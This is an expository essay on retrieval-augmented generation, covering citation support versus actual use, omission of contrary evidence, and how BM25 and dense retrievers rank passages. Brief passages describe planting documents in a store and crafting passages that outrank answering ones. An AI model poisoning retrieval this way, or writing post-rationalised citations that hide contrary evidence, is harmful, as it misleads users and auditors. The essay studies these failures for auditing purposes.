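# Retrieval-augmented generation as an inspectable knowledge interface

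## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what it promised

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building question-answering software around a language model. Before the model writes anything, a search component called the retriever searches a separate collection of documents, called the knowledge store. It picks a few short extracts that look relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model, called the generator, writes its answer from the question and the extracts, and most products then show links to the documents. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*.

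### Knowledge in the weights

A language model can answer many questions without consulting any documents. Given "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom", even a model from 2018 fills in "pound". Whatever makes this possible is in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and researchers call it parametric knowledge. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *REALM* that it is hard to determine what knowledge a network stores and where.

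The most direct way to read parametric knowledge is to have the model write it out. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) did this on a large scale in *LLMPEDIA*. They had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia article from memory about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then followed the links in each article to new subjects until they had about a million articles. They checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and a selection of websites. For randomly chosen subjects, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, contradicted 1.2%, and could not settle the other 30.5%. The unsettled claims may be obscure but true, or they may be invented, and readers cannot tell which from the articles alone. The articles also contain only what the model produced under one prompt, so a fact missing from them may still be stored in the weights.

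Correcting the weights is harder than reading them. Several methods try to edit a single fact by changing a small part of the network. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and most collapsed when edits were made one after another. The method that held up best, AlphaEdit, got Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give the new answer about 69% of the time. It scored below 9% both on keeping unrelated answers unchanged and on carrying the new fact over to questions that depend on it. A simple baseline that leaves the weights alone and retrieves the new fact as text beat all nine, but it answered more slowly.

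Their explanation is geometric. Inside a layer of the network, activity varies a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Suppose an edit shifts the layer's output by an amount *c* along one direction, and the normal spread of activity in that direction, measured over *n* samples, is σ/√*n*. The relative change is then

*R* = √*n* · |*c*| / σ

so a shift that would be trivial elsewhere swamps a direction in which σ is tiny. In the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they list, the largest σ is at least four million times the smallest. Ren and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for others to test, and they do not rule out that better-constrained edits could work.

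Developers publish a training cutoff for most models, but a model's knowledge does not stop cleanly at that date. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events to find the dates at which their answers got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 showed two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, against a stated cutoff of January 2025. GPT-OSS-120B showed a drop in September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024 and the model's answer when asked for its cutoff was September 2021.

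In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with dated economic facts. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance on facts dated after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. Pęzik and colleagues had put the cutoff of Llama 3.3 at October 2023. Both measurements may well be right, since Pęzik and colleagues used news stories, while Qian, Wang and colleagues used monthly statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions. A model probably has different cutoffs for different kinds of fact. Asking a model whether it knows a fact does not help much. GPT-5 picked the correct value for 76% of the facts that could not be guessed from the month before, but chose an "I know this" option only 38% of the time.

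Some information was never in the training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, lists private code and internal company documents among the things a general-purpose model cannot supply from its weights.

### One question through the pipeline

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) includes the example question "Who is the bad guy in Lord of the Rings?" A retrieval system does most of the computation needed to answer it before anyone types it.

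Whole documents are usually too long to hand to the generator, so software first cuts them into passages, also called chunks. Karpukhin and colleagues took the English Wikipedia of 20 December 2018, removed tables, infoboxes and lists, and cut the rest into 100-word blocks, each with its article's title in front. That gave 21,015,324 passages. Commercial systems tend to use longer passages. The default in OpenAI's *Vector Stores* is 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with 400 shared between neighbouring passages, so a sentence cut off at the end of one passage usually appears whole in the next. If somebody removes the tables at this stage, the system cannot retrieve them later.

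The next step is to build the index, the data structure that makes the passages searchable. In the neural version, a model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in this case) that works like coordinates on a map, where texts with similar meanings are close together. A passage's embedding does not depend on the question, so the software can compute all 21 million in advance.

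When the question arrives, the software embeds it too, and the retriever returns the *k* passages whose embeddings are closest, known as the "top *k*". Typically, *k* is between five and a hundred. For our question, the passage we want describes Sala Baker as the actor who played the villain Sauron, and contains neither "bad" nor "guy". Many systems combine this kind of search with ordinary word matching. The file search tool that OpenAI documented for its Assistants interface runs both, but first rewrites the user's query, sometimes into several parallel searches. The retriever may therefore receive different text from what the user typed.

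A second, slower model called a reranker may then reorder the results. It reads the question and a candidate passage together, whereas the retriever only compares two lists of numbers. Each score depends on both the question and the passage, so the reranker can't compute scores in advance and works only on a short list, not the whole store. Lewis and colleagues didn't use a reranker, but OpenAI's tool includes one.

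Now the generator writes. In most current systems the software pastes the surviving passages and the question into a single input (up to 20 passages in OpenAI's tool) and the model produces its answer, here "Sauron". The original design worked differently. The generator read the question *x* with each passage *z* separately, and the system added up the probabilities of an answer *y*, weighting each by how strongly the retriever had favoured that passage:

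*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), summed over the top *k* passages

A variant called RAG-Token repeats the sum for every token, so different passages can contribute different words. This also produces a weight for each passage at each token. When RAG-Token wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, one passage had most of the weight at the start of the title "The Sun Also Rises" and another at the start of "A Farewell to Arms". After the first token of each title, the weights evened out. Lewis and colleagues inferred that the generator could finish the titles from parametric knowledge, and the same generator completed them without retrieval. A system that pastes all the passages into one input does not produce these weights as a by-product.

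The 2020 models output only an answer. Citations were added later, either as markers that the generator writes into its text or as references that the surrounding software attaches. According to OpenAI's *File search*, the answer includes annotations that refer to files, but the response omits the retrieved passages unless the developer requests them. So a user may see the name of a long file when the generator received one 800-token passage from it.

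Engineers can log most of these steps. From splitting and indexing, they can keep the passages, the chunk settings and the name of the embedding model. For retrieval, they can use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Gen AI* conventions define one field for the query text and another for the retrieved documents, each with an identifier and a score ("doc_456", 0.87). A team can also store the reranker's order and, optionally, the generator's full input and answer. An older version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any tool that records prompts and answers to let operators turn that recording off, partly because users type private information into prompts. A team that turns recording off keeps the identifiers and scores but not the text, so it can reconstruct what the generator received only if the store still holds the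 same version of each passage.

### The claim of 2020

Lewis and colleagues begin with three problems with purely parametric models: they cannot easily expand or revise their knowledge, they give little insight into their predictions, and they hallucinate. They write that adding an external store can address "some of these issues" because the model's knowledge "can be directly revised and expanded" and the knowledge it accesses can be "inspected and interpreted". They later attribute both properties to the store being raw text, which makes it "human-readable" and "human-writable".

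The wording is narrower than the reputation it acquired. It covers a person's ability to inspect what the system retrieved, but not to see why the retriever picked a passage or what the generator did with it.

Lewis and colleagues tested revision directly by swapping a 2016 index for a 2018 one and asking about world leaders. Their evidence on inspection is weaker. In 71% of cases on a fact-checking task, the top retrieved passage came from an article that human annotators had marked as evidence. In 90%, at least one of the top ten passages did. But these figures count matching articles, and a matching article can still yield the wrong passage. When no retrieved passage contained the answer to a question, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. Lewis and colleagues count this as an advantage over systems that can only copy answers out of text. It does help accuracy, but it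 is a problem for anyone who wants to trace an answer to its source. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages, but others presumably came from the model's weights, and the output doesn't show which.

Most of the parts came from two earlier projects. Karpukhin and colleagues built the retriever, which placed a passage containing the answer in its top five for 65.2% of questions, against 42.9% for BM25, the standard word-matching method. A few months earlier, Guu and colleagues had trained a retriever and a language model together. They aimed to capture knowledge "in a more modular and interpretable way", and their system beat a model without retrieval that was thirty times its size. Their appendix reports that when they replaced the text store with a newer copy of Wikipedia, some answers updated correctly, but the model kept naming Thatcher as the prime minister of the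 United Kingdom.

### Three promises

Engineers and people who write about AI safety took three promises from this work. One is an auditable source, which lets a reader trace an answer to a text that a person wrote and check it. Guu and colleagues had already argued that users need this provenance to trust an answer.

Retrieval-augmented generation also promised a replaceable knowledge store. An operator can change the store without changing the generator, which looks like a better option than editing weights, given the results on weight editing. An operator can also replace the generator and keep the store. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) emphasizes this second advantage. Knowledge written into weights belongs to one model and has to be written again from the explicit records into each new generation, so the records should remain the authoritative version.

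The last promise is that a generator does not need to store every fact in its parameters, because it can retrieve facts from documents. A small model with a large document store might then perform as well as a much larger model. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a controlled experiment, training models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch and giving them stores of different sizes. A small store, with one token per model parameter, typically gave 91% of the largest improvement found in the experiment.

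Two of their other results fit the promise less well. Retrieval helped small models more when measured by the probability they gave the right answer, but larger and better-trained models gained more on most of the multiple-choice tests, where the right answer has to score higher than the wrong ones. When Singh and colleagues filled the store with text from a model's own training data, 72 to 92% of the benefit remained. At least in models this small, much of what retrieval does is return text the model has already trained on. A generator still seems to need a fair amount of knowledge to make good use of retrieved text.

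### Where readers meet it

By 2026 RAG is ordinary infrastructure. The store described in OpenAI's *Retrieval* automatically splits, embeds and indexes the files a developer adds, and the developer doesn't have to train anything. Most readers encounter RAG when chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini search the web and show links under their answers. Perplexity built its whole product around answering this way, and Google's NotebookLM does the same with documents that the user uploads. Companies use RAG in customer help desks and internal search tools to draw on their own manuals, tickets and policies. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) already treats the single pass from question to passages to answer as "standard RAG", a fixed workflow that it contrasts with agentic search, in which the model plans its own searches.

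## What it means for a source to be consulted, supporting or used

A link beside an answer can mean that the retriever returned the page, that the generator received text from it, that the page supports the sentence next to the link, or that the generator wrote that sentence because of the page. A citation can be correct in some of these senses and still mislead a reader who assumes the others.

### Retrieved, opened and cited

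In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with built-in web search, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Their prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026. Luna ran one search, received 18 results and opened none. It answered yes and cited an article on PayPal's website. The article was out of date, because Enrique Lores had become CEO on 1 March.

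It is hard to say whether Luna consulted that article, because Luna received at most a snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows with each result. With OpenAI's own search, Luna answered 53.6% of the time without opening any page. A passage being retrieved is therefore different from its being in the prompt. It is retrieved when the search component returns it, and it is in the prompt when its text reaches the generator. In a simple pipeline, most retrieved passages enter the prompt, though the reranker may drop some. In web search, a long page may count as retrieved even if only a snippet of it reached the generator.

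Developers can usually tell from logs which sources a system retrieved and which its answer cites, although vendors use the word "citation" differently. OpenAI's *Web search* describes separate log entries for running a search, opening a page and searching within a page, and a separate list of cited addresses. Google Cloud has one field for the retrieved references and another that connects them to the generated text. xAI's *Citations* applies the word to every source the model came across, including some that the answer never refers to, and treats links inside the answer as a separate kind. Elsewhere in its documentation, OpenAI says its inline links mark where sources "were used". That is a claim about what caused the text, but the link holds only an address, a title and a position in the answer.

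### Support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a widely used standard for support, called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). Suppose a system answers that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out, and cites a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The claim meets the standard because a reader can subtract the dates and agree that, according to the paragraph, Harrison was 25.

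Let *P* be the parts of a collection that the system points to. A sentence *s* is attributable to *P* if a generic reader would accept, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to *P*, *s*", reading *s* as a claim made at the time of the exchange.

The sentence first has to make sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" does not, so the annotator uses the earlier conversation to work out who "he" is and when he was 25. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at this stage because annotators who can see it may use it to fill gaps in the sentence. Once they see the source, annotators have to reject a claim that changes even small details of it or leaves out important context.

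People can still disagree about how much background knowledge to allow. For example, a source might give the lengths of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim be that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader has to know that those three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each example and took the majority view.

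Readers can easily overlook the time *t*. The PayPal article may have been accurate when it appeared, but an old article cannot show who ran the company in August 2026. A strict reader would therefore reject the citation, even though the name is right and a hurried reader would accept it. The AIS test does not check whether the source is true, so a false document can fully support a false claim. Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to other measures.

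### Use

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "attribution". A corroborative attribution points to a source that backs up the claim, by containing the same words, paraphrasing it or logically implying it. It does not depend on how the model works, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if another model wrote it. A contributive attribution points to a source that helped cause the output, so it holds only for a particular model.

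Their formal definition of contribution, which concerns training data, compares the model with a copy trained without the source. Suppose the model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If the copy answers "3,475,000 metres", the source made no difference, since the meaning is the same. If the copy answers "At least 3,000 kilometres", the source contributed, because the vaguer answer doesn't imply the exact one.

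Worledge and colleagues suggest asking what the model would have written without a given passage in its prompt. *ContextCite* (2024) adopts the contributive sense for passages and gives a good reason for doing so. When a model misreads a passage and writes something false, the claim may have no corroborating source, but the misread passage still contributed to it, and a person who finds that passage can correct the error.

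*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document was also retrieved by the system and causally influenced the statement. For example, two models might each be asked for the capital of Germany and given a retrieved document that names Berlin. If one model answers from the document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the other answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees, its citation is correct but post-rationalised, because the document did not influence the answer.

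Other researchers use "faithful" in different ways. Walters and colleagues call a citation unfaithful when the cited page contradicts the answer, which is a failure of support.

The two Berlin answers are identical, so telling them apart requires an experiment. The obvious one is to delete the passage and see whether the answer changes. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) explains why this can fail. Suppose a passage correctly states that a certain command works in version 1 of a programming library, and the model also learned this in training. Either source is enough for the right answer, so deleting the passage doesn't change the answer, and the passage gets a score close to zero, as if it were irrelevant.

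Trinh and colleagues distinguish between a necessary passage, without which the model gets the answer wrong, and a sufficient one, which lets the model get the answer right with little else. They argue that a passage containing the needed knowledge should score highly even if the model's weights also contain it. That is reasonable for deciding which evidence to keep, but if a passage counts as used whenever it would have been sufficient, use becomes hard to distinguish from support.

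Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test whether a model relied on the retrieved passages by replacing a fact in them instead of deleting it. They change a date or number throughout the passages, including the titles, and ask the question again. If the new answer contains the false value, the model relied on the passages, and if it contains the original value, the model relied on memory. They discard cases where the answer contains both values or neither.

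Unlike deletion, counterfactual substitution forces the model to either follow the edited passage or reject it, but it does so by creating a conflict that was absent from the original run. A model might rely on a passage when it looks right and reject the edited version because the new date looks wrong. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this. They also found that a model can know a fact and still not answer from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims they tested, yet it followed the edited passage in 191 of them. Substitution is therefore good evidence of use, but it should not define use. A passage is used when it causally influences the claim the generator writes, whether or not a particular experiment can detect the influence.

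### A recalled drug interaction

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, describe a medical system that receives a question about drug interactions. The model recalls the answer from its training and attaches a citation to a document that happens to confirm it.

If a retrieved document is in the prompt and supports the answer but did not contribute to it, a citation to that document passes the AIS test and is corroborative and correct, but it is also post-rationalised. Van Dort and Heuss give some reason to think this can happen. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whether the model added a citation depended heavily on names in the question matching names in the document, and they suggest that the citation process can run in parallel with the process that produces the answer. They studied one model and did not trace how it produced its answers.

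A reliable page about a drug interaction is good evidence about the interaction, whether or not the model used it to produce its answer. Abbas and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they argue that a passage lacks "confirmatory power" if it agrees with a claim it did not produce. But a doctor who reads the answer should not count the answer and the page as independent evidence, since the model may have picked the page because it agreed. And a pharmacist who corrects an error on the page cannot assume that the system's answer will change.

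### A contrary passage left out

Suppose someone asks whether two drugs are safe to take together, and the retriever returns five passages. Four report no problems and the fifth reports dangerous bleeding. The generator answers that the combination is safe and cites the four. Each cited passage supports the claim and may well have influenced it, so every citation can be faithful, but the answer is still misleading because it omits the report of bleeding.

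The definitions above miss this because they apply to one claim and the passages cited for it. Rashkin and colleagues reject claims for missing context, but only context in the cited source. Worledge and colleagues get closer with "attribution recall", the share of all a claim's supporting sources that the system cites. They mention drug efficacy as a subject where readers might need every relevant study. But only supporting sources count towards recall, so a system that cited all four favourable passages would score 100%. An auditor would also need a measure of contradictions, which Worledge and colleagues propose for fact-checking.

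*Time to REFLECT* (2026) calls this kind of failure "evidence omission". In its example, an edit removes the main findings about inflammation in mice from a research agent's notes, and what remains still reads plausibly. Doctors also have reason to worry about omission. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), GPT-4o cited only 48.5% of the relevant passages that the retriever had found, although the uncited ones did not necessarily contradict the answer. Readers can't discover uncited passages from an answer's citations, but they can find them in a retrieval log, so it is worth recording what the system retrieved, even though retrieving a passage doesn't show that it supports the answer or that the system used it.

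### The argument for an inspectable store

The promise that grew out of Lewis and colleagues' work is stronger than their own claim, and it needs five premises:

1. People can state and check why the retriever selected a passage.
2. The cited passage supports the claim.
3. The passage produced the claim.
4. Changing the store changes the answers.
5. Somebody accountable controls what the store contains.

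Therefore, people who audit and edit the store also audit and edit the system's answers.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 can fail for different claims, so if each holds for 95% of claims, all three might hold together for as few as 85%. Premises 3 and 4 are separate. A passage may have produced a claim, yet after an operator deletes the passage, the generator may give the same answer from memory or from another passage in the store. Premise 4 failed when Guu and colleagues updated their store and the model still named Thatcher.

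If any one premise fails, a weaker conclusion still holds. For example, if nobody can explain the retriever's choice, a reader can still open the cited passage and check it. But the reader loses a reason to think that the retriever did not skip something better, or something that contradicts the answer.

If the passage does not support the claim, the citation can still help readers find the error, because they can open the link and see the mismatch. If the generator used the passage but misread it, an editor can also rewrite the confusing sentence in the passage.

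A reader can verify a claim against a cited passage that supports it, even if the passage did not produce the claim. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether two drugs interact. It is not enough for an investigator who wants to know why the system recommended a dangerous dose, because the cited passage may not have influenced the recommendation.

If changing the store does not change the answers, people can still check the answers against the store. An operator who finds a mismatch then has to fix it outside the store, for example by replacing the generator or blocking the answer.

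Losing control of the store is different because it turns premises 3 and 4 into weaknesses. A generator that reliably follows its passages will also follow one that an attacker has planted. A reader may still be able to trace the false answer to the planted document, but only by looking at the source and recognizing that something is wrong with it. A generator that makes little use of the store is harder to attack this way but also harder to correct, because changes to the store have less effect on its answers.

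Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion is too strong for the answer that left out the bleeding report. Premises 2 and 3 are about cited passages, so they show that people can audit each cited claim, but not that they can audit the whole answer. Auditing the whole answer requires comparing it with everything the retriever returned and searching the store for relevant passages the retriever missed.

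## Why a passage was chosen by keyword or neural search

An auditor looking for passages that a retriever missed needs to know why it chose the ones it returned. The argument's first premise is that people can state and check that reason. They usually can with lexical search, which scores a passage by adding up points for the words it shares with the query. Dense retrieval compares the query's embedding with the passage's and produces a single number, which doesn't show a reader why the passage was chosen.

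### Points for shared words

BM25 dates from the 1990s and is still the usual baseline. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, give the score of a passage *D* for a query *Q* as

score(*Q*, *D*) = Σ IDF(*t*) · *f*(*t*, *D*) · (*k*₁ + 1) / (*f*(*t*, *D*) + *k*₁ · *K*), summed over the words *t* in the query

where

IDF(*t*) = ln[(*N* − *n*(*t*) + 0.5) / (*n*(*t*) + 0.5)]

*K* = 1 − *b* + *b* · (length of *D*) / (average length)

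IDF, short for inverse document frequency, is the weight of a word. *N* is the number of passages in the store and *n*(*t*) is the number that contain the word, so rare words have large weights and very common words have almost none. *f*(*t*, *D*) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage. Each repetition adds less than the one before, and the fraction never exceeds *k*₁ + 1. *K* is 1 for a passage of average length and larger for a longer passage, which lowers that passage's score. Engineers choose the constants *k*₁, which controls how quickly the gain from repetition shrinks, and *b*, which controls how much length matters. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev, 2026) used the default values *k*₁ = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4.

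Suppose a store holds 10,000 passages with an average length of 100 words, and someone searches for "warfarin bleeding". "Warfarin", the name of a blood thinner, occurs in 20 passages and "bleeding" in 400, which gives them weights of 6.188 and 3.177. Passage A is 100 words long and contains "warfarin" once and "bleeding" twice. Passage B is 150 words long and contains "bleeding" five times, but it refers to the drug only by a brand name, Coumadin.

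| | *K* | Points for "warfarin" | Points for "bleeding" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 1.0 | 6.188 × 1 = 6.19 | 3.177 × 1.310 = 4.16 | 10.35 |
| Passage B | 1.2 | 0 | 3.177 × 1.5625 = 4.96 | 4.96 |

The multiplier 1.310 comes from (2 × 1.9) / (2 + 0.9), and 1.5625 comes from (5 × 1.9) / (5 + 0.9 × 1.2).

Passage A ranks first because it contains the rare word. Passage B scores slightly higher for "bleeding", and would score another 0.15 points if it were of average length. The formula also predicts that if an editor changed one "Coumadin" in passage B to "warfarin", the passage's score would rise to about 10.6 and it would overtake passage A. Anyone can test this by making the change and searching again, so the first premise holds for BM25.

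The calculation explains only why passage A matched the query better than passage B, but passage B may still be more useful.

An old score can also be hard to reproduce, because it depends on word counts from the whole store, which change as people add documents. *Hierarchical BM25* (Deshpande and Sundararaman, 2026) describes a search system for a billion documents, split into about a thousand groups. When each group used its own counts, two documents with identical word frequencies could get scores that differed by a factor of 1.6, so all groups now share one table. The system searches only the most promising groups for each query, so it can miss a document without ever scoring it. On a smaller store of 500,000 documents, searching 5 to 10% of the groups recovered 83 to 92% of the total score that a full search would have found.

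### One number for a whole passage

A dense retriever's score is usually the dot product of the query's embedding *q* and the passage's embedding *x*, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

score = *q*₁*x*₁ + *q*₂*x*₂ + … + *q*₇₆₈*x*₇₆₈

The neural search score is also a sum, and an engineer can print all 768 terms. Suppose passage A scores 0.71 and passage B scores 0.68. The 0.03 between them is the sum of 768 small differences. In BM25 each term belongs to a word, but here the 412th number doesn't stand for "warfarin" or anything else people have a name for. A neural network computed every number from the whole passage. According to Velev, the score is not a sum of independent contributions from words. A normal log therefore records the two scores but not why A scored higher.

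Researchers can learn more with special tools. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used DecompX, which splits each embedding into parts that belong to individual tokens. They then drew heat maps showing how much each pair of query and passage tokens added to the score. In one failed search, the pairing of "esteban gomez" in the query with "estevao gomes" in the passage added little to the score. They used the maps on 60 failed searches to find suspected causes, then tested those causes in controlled experiments.

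### What raises a neural score

The experiments used pairs of passages that differed in one respect. Fayyaz and colleagues built them from Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked the sentence that states each fact, with 250 queries for each comparison. They ran six dense retrievers and found four tendencies:

- **Short passages score higher.** For a question about the *Simpsons* episode "Lost Verizon", a passage with only the answering sentence beat one in which the plot followed that sentence.
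- **Early text counts for more.** The same sentence about the engineer Wonyong Sung raised the score more at the start of a passage than at the end.
- **Exact spelling counts for more.** A question about "Seyhun" favoured a passage with that spelling over one about "Houshang Seyhoun", who is the same man.
- **Repeating a name helps**, even when the repetition adds nothing to the answer.

BM25 shares three of these tendencies. It lowers the score of long passages, rewards repetition and requires exact matches, but it ignores position. An engineer can read BM25's rule about length and adjust it by changing *b*. A dense retriever has no written rule about length, so researchers had to discover its tendency by experiment, and it has no constant to adjust.

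Fayyaz and colleagues also combined these tendencies. In one example, they asked who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity* and had retrievers choose between two passages. One repeated the game's title three times and said that reviews were mixed. The other named the publisher, but in the middle of a text about a town in Nigeria. In tests like this, even the best retrievers picked the passage with the answer less than 10% of the time. This failure rate doesn't represent ordinary searches, because the passage with the answer was mostly about something else, and a person skimming might reject it too. The result matters more for security, since it shows how to write a passage that ranks highly without answering the question. A generator given the passages that the retrievers favoured performed 34% worse than it did with no passages.

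Findings like these describe what a retriever does on average. They can suggest to an auditor why one passage ranked above another in a particular case, but they don't establish the reason. They may be more useful for predicting omissions. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf dense retrievers have blind spots for particular entities, and that small models trained on the embeddings can predict which ones. The owner of a document store could use such predictions to check important names before anyone searches for them.

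### Sets of passages that no query can return

Even if we knew what every number in an embedding meant, a dense retriever might still be unable to return certain combinations of passages. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and four passages sit on a circle at north, east, south and west. A query is another point on the circle, and the retriever returns the two passages closest to it. Those two are always neighbours, so no query can return north and south together. More dimensions allow more combinations, and *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on how many are possible for a given number of dimensions.

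Let the queries and the *n* passages be vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions. Suppose that for every possible set of *k* passages, some query scores each passage in the set at least 2γ higher than every passage outside it. The number γ is the margin, and a larger margin means that small errors are less likely to change the result. The theorem says that

(number of sets of *k* passages) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^*d*

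The proof is short. Take two different sets, *S* and *T*, with queries *u* and *w*. Pick a passage *i* that is in *S* but not in *T*, and a passage *j* that is in *T* but not in *S*. Query *u* scores *i* at least 2γ above *j*, and query *w* scores *j* at least 2γ above *i*. Adding the two inequalities gives

(*u* − *w*) · (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ) ≥ 4γ

Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the second bracket has length at most 2. The first must then have length at least 2γ, so any two queries are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ centered on the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ. In *d* dimensions, volume is proportional to the *d*th power of the radius, so the large ball has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^*d* small ones.

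With a margin of 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, the theorem requires at least this many dimensions:

| Passages in the store | *k* = 2 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

Embeddings in use have between a few hundred and about 4,000 dimensions, so the theorem is no obstacle for a system that retrieves ten passages, even from a store of a billion.

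The larger entries are poor evidence that longer embeddings would help. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that when every set of *k* passages in a large store has to be retrievable, the best possible margin is about 1/(2√*k*), however many dimensions there are. For *k* = 100 that is 0.05, so no embedding of any length could reach the margin of 0.1 that the last two columns assume. They also showed that the best margin needs a number of dimensions proportional to *k* · log(*n*/*k*), which grows slowly with the size of the store, *n*.

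Far fewer dimensions are needed when no margin is required. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an older result that 2*k* + 1 dimensions are always enough, so five are enough for pairs. That result only shows that suitable vectors exist in theory. For a store of 46 documents, the margin that Bangachev and colleagues could guarantee in five dimensions is about 0.00000001, which is less than the rounding error of an ordinary 32-bit number.

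Weller and colleagues also tested how many dimensions are needed in practice, using vectors that don't come from any text, which they call free embeddings. An optimizer adjusted these vectors directly until every pair of passages had a query that returned it, and the researchers added passages until this failed. For 100 passages, the optimizer needed more than 18 dimensions, although the theorem's minimum is 4. Extending the curve from small cases, they estimated that 768 dimensions would fail above 1.7 million passages and 4,096 dimensions above 250 million. Those estimates depend partly on how the optimizer measures error. Bangachev and colleagues compared Weller and colleagues' measure with the sigmoid loss, which succeeded with far fewer dimensions.

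### A simple test that embeddings fail

Weller and colleagues then wrote LIMIT, a dataset in plain English. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things a person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes apples?" Each question has exactly two correct documents. All the correct documents come from a group of 46, because 46 documents form 1,035 pairs, just enough to give each question its own pair.

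The embedding models tested struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents in the top hundred. In a smaller version of the test with only 46 documents, none of the models reliably ranked both correct documents in the top twenty. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them and the 46 documents in one input.

Researchers disagree about the reason. Weller and colleagues blame the number of dimensions. They trained an embedding model on similar questions about other items, and it hardly improved, placing only 2.8% of the correct documents in the top ten. But S and colleagues note that the five dimensions needed in theory are far fewer than the models have. When they trained a model on part of LIMIT, the share in the top ten rose from about 1% to about 40%, so they blame unfamiliar text and a mismatch between how close embeddings are and how relevant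 the documents are. The training also reduced the model's recall on ordinary web searches by more than 40%.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested whether retrieval fails because of the passage embeddings or the query embeddings. They kept the passage embeddings fixed and searched for the best possible query embedding for each question, using the list of correct documents as a guide. On nearly all of 20 datasets, such a query could retrieve at least 95% of the correct documents. The embeddings that real models computed for the same questions rarely retrieved more than 50%, so the problem was in the query embeddings.

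Training fixed this only for questions the models had already seen. On BRIGHT, a set of difficult questions that need reasoning, a trained version of Qwen3-Embedding-4B retrieved 98% of the correct documents for its training questions and 25% for new ones. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that a different training method might do better. They also constructed a task in which a small network could retrieve perfectly, but any learner that sees the training data only through averages would need an exponential number of steps to beat chance. The task is contrived, and a learner that looks at individual examples can solve it quickly, so it shows that such an obstacle can exist, but not that real retrievers face it.

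Embedding dimension probably explains few of the omissions in current systems. VentureBeat quotes the LIMIT researchers as saying that repeatedly returning one relevant document instead of the full set is "a clear indication" of the geometric limit. After the experiment by Wikum and colleagues, that diagnosis is hard to accept without further tests, because a badly placed query vector would cause the same symptom.

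### When the words differ

BM25 does very well on LIMIT, where Clavié and colleagues found 94% of the correct documents in its top ten results. BM25 in effect has tens of thousands of dimensions, one for each word in the vocabulary, and the questions in LIMIT repeat the exact words of the documents.

Weller and colleagues removed that advantage by replacing the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, and the Qwen3 embedding model's fell by 38.9%. BM25 then did worse than most of the embedding models. Passage B has the same problem when it uses the word "Coumadin" and the person searched for "warfarin".

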